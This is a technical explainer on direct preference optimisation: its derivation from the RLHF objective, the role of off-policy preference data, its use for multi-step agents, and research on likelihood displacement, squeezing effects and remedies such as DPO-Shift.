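# Off-policy preference data in direct preference optimisation, and why multi-step tasks strain the method

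## How DPO learns from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains language models on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the better one. Training raises the model's probability of writing the better response relative to its probability of writing the worse one. DPO takes little compute and is fairly easy to run because it needs no second model to score responses and the model generates no new text during training.

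Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way of fitting a model to people's preferences. RLHF has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). People then compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the explicit reward model, is trained on their choices to score any response. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favour responses that score well. DPO combines the last two stages into one. When it appeared, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, according to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course. Within months, openly released models such as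 Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 relied on DPO. Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, still use it or a related method, though Lambert thinks DPO now leads to a solid model but not the best one.

DPO has two difficulties that stem from the way its formula works. First, the response pairs often come from a source that differs from the model being trained, such as another model, people, or an older version of the same model. Second, language models now work as agents that search, run code and click through websites, where success depends on a long series of actions.

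### From rewards to preferences

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over what it writes or does next, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so this probability is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Software therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

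A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, $y_w$ (preferred, the "winner") and $y_l$ (dispreferred, the "loser"). To learn from pairs one needs some account of how preferences arise, and DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

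$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this property.

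The Bradley-Terry model simplifies real preferences. *Lecture 8* of the same course lists several ways they depart from it, including that they drift over time, depend on context and framing, and can be intransitive. People sometimes favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no set of single scores can reproduce that pattern. RLHF makes the same simplification, because its reward model is trained to produce scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula.

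### The objective and its optimum

RLHF and DPO also share an objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \Big\{\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \Big\}$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures this distance as the average, over responses that $\pi$ generates, of $\log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is zero only when the two policies are identical. $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of distance. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained to maximise reward without the penalty can collapse onto a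 few high-scoring answers.

For any given reward function, a few lines of algebra solve this problem exactly. Write the KL divergence as an average and merge it with the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y) \right]$$

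Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses and so is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum mends that. Call the sum $Z(x)$:

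$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The problem now reads

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x)\Big]$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is the one that minimises the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with every probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that they sum to 1.

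For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing by their sum, $Z = 2.793$, gives optimal probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The best response rises from 0.2 to 0.53, but the worst still has a probability of 0.18. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the best response would have a probability above 99.9%.

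### Deriving the loss

The formula for $\pi^*$ is exact and nearly useless as it stands. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of a hundred tokens each. The step that made DPO possible was to read the formula backwards. Take logarithms of both sides and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

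Any reward function can now appear as a comparison between two policies, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x) \right)$$

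Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel, and the formula no longer contains the sum that nobody can compute. In the toy case, the log-ratios of the second and third responses are $-0.027$ and $0.973$. Each is below the true reward by $\log Z = 1.027$, so their difference is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards. If the two responses answered different prompts, two different values of $Z$ would remain in the formula. This problem also arises in tasks with many steps.

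What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters), and to choose $\theta$ so that the observed preferences become as probable as possible. Minimising the negative logarithm of their probability does this. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward of a response, and in terms of it the DPO loss is

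$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) \big) \Big]$$

The average is over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. DPO uses the same loss that trains an explicit reward model, but replaces the reward model's score with the language model's log-ratio.

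Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality, provided the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. For any reward function, there is a policy whose log-ratio matches it up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount affects neither the Bradley-Terry preferences nor the optimal policy. The proof shows which rewards the formula can express, but not how well a finite set of pairs identifies the right one.

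### One loss by hand

In this example, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the preferred response names Canberra, and the dispreferred response names Sydney. To keep the arithmetic simple, the probabilities below are invented and far larger than those of real responses.

| | Reference policy | Current policy | Ratio | Log of ratio | Implicit reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
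| Canberra (preferred) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Sydney (dispreferred) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.069 |

The margin is $0.041 - (-0.069) = 0.110$. The logistic function turns it into a predicted chance of 0.527 that Canberra is preferred, and the loss is $-\log 0.527 = 0.640$. Before training, the two policies were identical, so both ratios were 1, the margin was 0 and the loss was $\log 2 = 0.693$. The model has tripled the odds of Canberra against Sydney, from 1:2 to 3:2, but the loss has fallen only slightly. With $\beta = 1$, the same probabilities give a margin of 1.10, a predicted chance of 0.75 and a loss of 0.288. A small $\beta$ makes the implicit reward grow slowly, so the policy has to move further from the reference before the loss on a pair becomes small. The loss therefore still includes a penalty on distance from the reference, although it has no explicit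 KL term.

The reference policy favoured Sydney and the trained policy favours Canberra, but the loss would be the same if the reference had also favoured Canberra and both ratios were unchanged. The loss depends on how much the probability of each response has changed relative to the reference, regardless of which response the trained policy ranks higher.

### What one update does

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters alters it fastest:

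$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

An update moves against this gradient. The bracket on the right sets the direction, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely.

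The factor $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the implicit rewards favour the rejected response more. In the Canberra example it is 0.47. It is 0.95 for a pair that the implicit rewards rank wrongly by three points and 0.05 for one they rank correctly by three points, so pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training. The factor $\beta$ scales the whole step. The reference policy is frozen and has no gradient, so it affects an update only through the weight.

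The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler loss without it, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of dispreferred ones. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over, and they dropped that loss from the summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

DPO did well in its original tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by present standards. It outperformed proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm of the time, on two tasks that each require only a single response. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO achieved more reward at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference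 summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO.

### Four distributions that are easy to confuse

The responses in those experiments came from different sources, which later turned out to matter. For the film reviews, the fine-tuned starting model wrote the responses in the pairs. For the summaries, a different model with similar training wrote them. A third task, dialogue, used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, with responses by a large language model whose identity Rafailov and colleagues did not know. They had no matching starting model, so they made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses alone, to bring the reference policy closer to the source of the data.

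Four distributions are in play, and only two of them appear in the loss formula.

| Distribution | Symbol | What it is | During offline DPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-collecting policy | $\mu$ | Whatever model, mixture of models or people produced the responses in the pairs | Stays as it was when the dataset was made |
| Reference policy | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | The frozen starting model | Stays fixed and supplies the denominators in the loss |
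| Current policy | $\pi_\theta$ | The model at a given moment of training | Changes with every update |
| Optimum | $\pi^*$ | The exact solution of the objective for a given reward, reference policy and $\beta$ | Remains unknown, as the target |

Much confusion comes from treating the data-collecting policy and the reference policy as the same. They are the same in the original recipe, where the reference policy writes both responses of every pair, but developers often reuse public datasets or take responses from several other models. Lambert gives the example of a pair whose preferred response comes from Qwen3-32B and whose dispreferred response comes from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and a developer may train a third model on that pair. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for the distributions,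 and its symbol for the data-collecting policy is $\mu$. In general reinforcement learning, this policy is called the behaviour policy.

The data-collecting policy determines which pairs the loss averages over, but it does not appear in the formula inside the brackets or in the formula for the optimum. With unlimited pairs that cover every possible response, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a model flexible enough to represent any policy, DPO would therefore reach the same $\pi^*$ whichever policy wrote the responses. The source of the data can affect the result only if one of these conditions fails, and in real training at least the first does.

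### On-policy and off-policy, offline and online

On-policy data are responses sampled from the current policy, and off-policy data are responses sampled from any other source. Data can be more or less off-policy, since a version of the model from ten updates ago is much closer to the current policy than a different company's model is. Offline training uses a dataset that is complete before the first update, while online training generates and labels new responses as the updates proceed.

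Off-policy and offline are often confused because the same data is often both, but the first term concerns which policy wrote the responses and the second concerns when they were written. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that off-policy reinforcement learning, which can learn from data by any policy, often keeps collecting new data during training and so is not offline. In preference training, the online and offline versions can use the same loss. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compare two versions whose losses differ only in the source of the responses, which is a fixed dataset for the offline version and $\pi_\theta$ for the online one.

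A dataset can also start on-policy and become off-policy during training. If a developer samples 1,000 answers to the Australian question from the starting model, and the probabilities in the example hold exactly, about 20 will be the Canberra response and 40 the Sydney response. These data are on-policy at the first update because the current policy is still the starting model. After some training, the current policy would give the Canberra response about 30 times in 1,000 and the Sydney response about 20 times, but the dataset still contains 20 and 40. At the first update, every margin is zero, so every pair has the same loss and the same weight of one half, whatever its source. The source affects the direction of the update from the start, but it affects the weights only after the first update.

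The literature uses "on-policy" more loosely than the strict definition. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs as on-policy if they come from the model in training or a recent checkpoint (a saved copy) of it. It generates them in one batch before training begins because fully online training is expensive, requiring a person or a reward model to judge new pairs throughout. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) test settings between fully online and offline training. They generate responses with a copy of the model and bring that copy up to date every $s$ updates. With $s = 1$, training is fully online. With $s = 100$, some updates use responses from a model 99 updates old. With $s = \infty$, the copy is never refreshed, which is ordinary offline DPO. In some runs they kept the reference policy frozen, and in others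 they updated it together with the generating copy.

### Agents, and methods that sample as they train

So far, each task has required only one response. An agent instead takes an action, observes the result, and acts again. The environment is whatever returns those results, such as a website, a program, a tool, or a simulated user. A step is one action and its result, and a trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task.

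Suppose someone asks an agent with a search engine for the birth year of the architect of the Sydney Opera House. The agent searches for the building's architect and gets a page that names Jørn Utzon. It then searches for Utzon's date of birth, gets 9 April 1918, and answers "1918". A checker compares this with the correct answer and gives a score of 1. The agent's three actions and the replies to them form the trajectory. The score is an outcome reward, a single number for the entire attempt that doesn't rate each search separately. Training code has to distinguish the queries and answer, which the model wrote, from the results, which came from the search engine. *CriticSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents, computes gradients only through the model's own reasoning, queries and answers, and masks out the search results.

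DPO can treat a whole trajectory as one long response, as *OffSeeker* (2026) does for a research agent. After supervised fine-tuning, a model attempts each task several times, and an evaluation scores each attempt. Each of the two highest-scoring attempts is paired with each of the two lowest-scoring ones, which gives up to four preference pairs per task and about 21,000 in total after filtering. The fine-tuned model both generates the data and serves as the reference policy, so the pairs are on-policy at the first update and become increasingly off-policy as training continues.

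The main alternatives to DPO sample from the current policy throughout training and score the samples. One is PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO runs the policy to collect trajectories, then makes several passes of updates over them before collecting more. For each action, it estimates an advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than a second network, the value function, predicted. Updates make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because the policy changes while PPO reuses a batch, it tracks the ratio of each action's current probability to its probability when sampled. It clips the objective to remove any incentive to push this ratio beyond a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, clipping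 raised the average normalised score from −0.39 to 0.82. In RLHF, the reward is the reward model's score minus a KL penalty.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It removes the value function, which in language model training is typically a network about as large as the policy. Instead, it samples a group of attempts at the same question (64 in DeepSeekMath) and uses their average reward as the expected reward. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in four succeeds, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. With an outcome reward, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one.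 The rewards may come from a reward model or from a rule-based program that checks each trajectory, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics. When all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Lanchantin and colleagues note that DPO has the same limit when its pairs come from right and wrong answers, because a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong yields no pair.

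## What the loss does with responses the model would rarely write

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the margin, so it has no term for anything else the model might write. If the model would almost never write either response, training can bring the loss close to zero while the model keeps giving its usual answer.

### A pair learned with almost no change in behaviour

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the model stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If $\beta = 1$ and the starting model is the reference policy, every gradient update on the DPO loss raises the preferred response's logit, lowers the dispreferred response's logit by the same amount, and leaves the third logit unchanged, whatever the three probabilities are.

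With an off-policy pair, the model might give each of the two responses a probability of 1% and a third response, its usual answer, 98%. If training raises the preferred response's logit by 1 and lowers the other's by 1, the usual answer still has a probability of 97%. With an on-policy pair, where the model gives the two responses 49% each, the same change raises the preferred response's probability to 87%.

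| | Off-policy pair, before | Off-policy pair, after | On-policy pair, before | On-policy pair, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 1% | 2.7% | 49% | 86.9% |
| Dispreferred response | 1% | 0.4% | 49% | 11.8% |
| Third response | 98% | 96.9% | 2% | 1.3% |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.127 |

The losses match because the margin goes from 0 to 2 in both cases. A developer watching only the loss would see the same progress in both models, though one now usually gives the preferred response and the other gives it less than 3% of the time.

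Further training on the off-policy pair helps slowly. The preferred logit has to rise by about 4.6 before the preferred response reaches 50% probability, and by then the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0001. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight at that point is still 0.29, so the problem is smaller, but the loss still doesn't act directly on the model's own answer.

Real networks share parameters across responses, so an update on one pair changes the probabilities of many responses, including the usual answer. The model can therefore learn more from an off-policy pair than this arithmetic suggests. Sharing parameters also means that an update can make the preferred response less likely, which cannot happen when each response has its own independent logit.

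### How the preferred response can lose probability

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, so that a DPO update moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the effects are proportional to

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\,\text{margin} \propto \|g_w - g_l\|^2$$

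The change in the margin is a square, so it is never negative. But the preferred response's log-probability falls whenever the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if a model has two parameters, with $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the preferred response's log-probability changes by $1 - 2 = -1$ unit and the dispreferred one's by $2 - 5 = -3$. Both responses become less likely, even though the margin grows by 2.

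During DPO training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall along with the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Several other groups had already observed falling likelihoods, and some attributed them to limited model capacity, long responses or the fine-tuning that comes before DPO.

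Razin and colleagues removed most of these possible causes by training on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After supervised fine-tuning on one-word answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one pair, repeated this with up to ten prompts, and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step. The probability of preferred tokens also fell in models trained without this fine-tuning.

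| Model | Preferred / dispreferred | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Main gain by step 5 | Main gain by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" | "Yes" and "yes" after a space |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" | "No" and "no" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No" | "No" |
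| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "Yes" | "yes", with and without a space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure" | "Sure" |

The most striking case is OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" to "Never". After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three fastest-rising tokens in all eight retained runs. By step 25, it had left that group, and nearly all the gains had gone to other spellings of "no". When Llama-3-8B's probability for the preferred token fell from 0.99 to 0.03, most of it moved to the same word with different capitalisation. The table reports the largest fall between any two steps, so it includes dips from which the token recovered. In Gemma-2B, the preferred token's probability ended well above where it started. These runs establish that displacement can occur with short responses and few examples, but they show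 a lasting shift to the opposite meaning less clearly than the headline figures suggest.

"Yes" can gain because of how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and a token's logit is the inner product of this embedding with the token's own vector. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their vectors, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way. Similar tokens have vectors that point in much the same direction, so the difference between them can be mostly unrelated to either token. In OLMo-1B, the difference has length 1.62 along the vector for "No" and 2.26 at right angles to it. In Gemma-2B, the lengths are 0.16 and 3.14, yet Gemma's fall was far smaller, so this ratio alone doesn't predict the size of the effect. Razin and colleagues also prove that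 if the hidden embedding is fixed and only the token vectors can change, training on a single pair of one-token responses never causes displacement, which agrees with the three-response example.

For longer responses, they derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response to get $H_w$, and do the same for the dispreferred one to get $H_l$. Then

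$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The CHES score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the preferred response's probability. To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, for all three models, preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement. CHES partly measures length. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have positive inner products, so a long dispreferred response raises the score whatever it contains.

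### Refusal training on the model's own responses

The most serious result in *Unintentional Unalignment* is that DPO training meant to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more harmful requests made them refuse fewer. For each unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model they were about to train. A second model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over other responses, and used a reward model to choose when both responses had the same label. One pass of DPO reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing.

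The pairs were therefore on-policy at the first update, and with about 370 of them in batches of 32, training lasted only a dozen updates. Likelihood displacement can have causes other than off-policy data. Here it occurred because the paired responses were similar, with both being refusals in over 70% of the pairs. DPO had to separate one refusal from another, as it had to separate "No" from "Never", and this moved probability from refusing to complying.

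Three further runs help to separate the causes. In the table, the numbers give the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on self-sampled pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| Same pairs, plus a term that rewards the preferred response's likelihood | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
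| Only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose most |
| Pairs written by other models and labelled by people | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

The pairs from other models were off-policy and caused no displacement. Each pair set a refusal against a non-refusal, which gave the model a clear contrast to learn. That run also used a learning rate five times lower, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data's source. In the filtered run, the preferred responses lost a lot of probability, but the model still refused more often. A fall in the preferred response's likelihood is therefore a poor measure of harm unless one also checks which responses became more likely.

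The models were small, and for the self-sampled pairs the researchers chose the largest learning rate at which training stayed stable. DPO often improves general chat ability despite displacement, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement may often be benign in that setting.

### Why unlikely responses make it worse

On-policy pairs can cause displacement too. To explain what is special about off-policy pairs, Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, point to what happens when training lowers the probability of a response that is already unlikely, which they call the squeezing effect.

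A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one response also raises the logit of every other response in proportion to that response's current probability, so the most likely of them gains most. In the off-policy case of the three-response example, a downward step of size 1 on the dispreferred response alone cuts the preferred response's probability from 1% to 0.4% and raises that of the model's own answer from 98% to 99.5%. In the on-policy case, the most likely alternative is the preferred response, and the same step raises its probability from 49% to 72%.

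Ren and Sutherland prove that when the loss pushes a response down, that response must lose probability and the most likely of the others must gain. This squeeze tends to be stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few options, as language models usually do, and when the response being pushed down is less likely. Off-policy responses tend to be ones to which the model gives little probability. This could explain why none of the responses they tracked in their DPO runs gained probability, including rewordings of the preferred one. The probability may have gone to whatever was already most likely under the model, which can include repeated phrases.

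The proof covers only the downward push. DPO also pushes the preferred response up, and in the three-response example the side effects of the two pushes cancel exactly, which is why the third logit did not change. In real text, they stop cancelling after the first token at which the two responses differ, because from then on the model predicts each response's tokens from different preceding words. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect is more complicated and leave a fuller analysis to later work. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that handle both images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already rates as very unlikely. For these responses the loss is small, but the downward push can remain disproportionately large, so the paper proposes regulating it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends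 the concern to methods that sample as they train, applying the same kind of analysis to GRPO and deriving a score meant to identify harmful tokens before each update.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe a similar decline in three parts: a drastic drop in the dispreferred response's likelihood, a degradation of training into mere suppression of that response, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the data. Their argument starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the two probabilities, written $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$:

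$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

As $\pi^-$ approaches zero, this ratio grows without bound and the gradient on the preferred response vanishes. The formula is correct but exaggerates the imbalance, because training adjusts logits, not probabilities. An appendix to *3D-Properties* shows that the gradients from the two responses are of the same scale with respect to individual token logits. Yan and colleagues maintain that the effect still matters over whole sequences, and argue that explicit reward models avoid it because their gradients are balanced. But DPO's gradients are just as balanced with respect to its implicit rewards, since the loss is the same. The remaining difference is that probabilities must sum to 1, so any probability one response loses must go to others, whereas a reward model can lower one score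 without raising another.

Their toy experiment links this to off-policy data. A small network chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts, and two of the ten never appear in the preference pairs. Responses that start at a probability of 0.12 represent on-policy data, and those that start at 0.02 represent off-policy data. When both responses in the pairs started at 0.12, the best response peaked at about 0.6 and little probability shifted to the unseen ones. Their explanation is that a dispreferred response with a higher starting probability takes longer to vanish, which leaves more time for useful learning. However, the toy network trained on its data up to 2,000 times, while a language model usually trains on each pair once or a few times.

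The results on real models were less clear-cut. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks.

| Source of preferred / dispreferred responses | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B / Baichuan2-33B | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset solutions / Baichuan2-33B | 32.9 | 44.2 |
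| Baichuan2-33B / Qwen-7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset solutions / Qwen-7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Pairs from Baichuan2-33B did best for both models. Fully off-policy pairs lowered the 13B model's score by more than five points but raised the 33B model's by two. The 13B model produced too few good answers of its own, so its "on-policy" pairs also came from the 33B model. Its best result therefore came from pairs that were off-policy in the strict sense. The experiment supports preferring data close to the model's own output, but not a rule that off-policy pairs always lower scores.

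### Remedies

The simplest fix adds the ordinary fine-tuning objective to the loss, as a term $-\gamma \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. Its upward push on the preferred response doesn't fade as the margin grows. In the three-response example, it also lowers the logit of the third response, the model's usual answer, which DPO alone never changes. However, the term trains the model to imitate the preferred response whether or not that response is any good. In the refusal experiment, adding the term reversed the displacement, but filtering out similar pairs raised refusal rates more. Filtering worked there only when Razin and colleagues kept 15% of the pairs or fewer.

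Another group of methods weakens the downward push. DPO-Shift, from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiplies the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Yang and colleagues attribute displacement to near-duplicate pairs, and UltraFeedback contains many of them. In one of their examples, the preferred and dispreferred responses are both the single word "Female." In another, the two responses differ by little more than the words "the protagonist".

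In the two-parameter example, setting $f = 0.5$ makes the update follow $g_w - 0.5\,g_l = (0, -0.5)$. The preferred response then stays level instead of losing a unit, but the margin grows by only 0.5 instead of 2. Yang and colleagues work out when this trade-off holds for a single update. DPO-Shift leaves the preferred response more likely than DPO does if the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ is positive, and the margin grows less if the overlap is smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$. A larger overlap would improve both. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3-8B, the preferred response would benefit in 71% of pairs, and the margin would grow less in 82%. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping $f$ close to 1, and report that DPO-Shift can beat DPO on a chat benchmark and does so consistently in direct comparisons.

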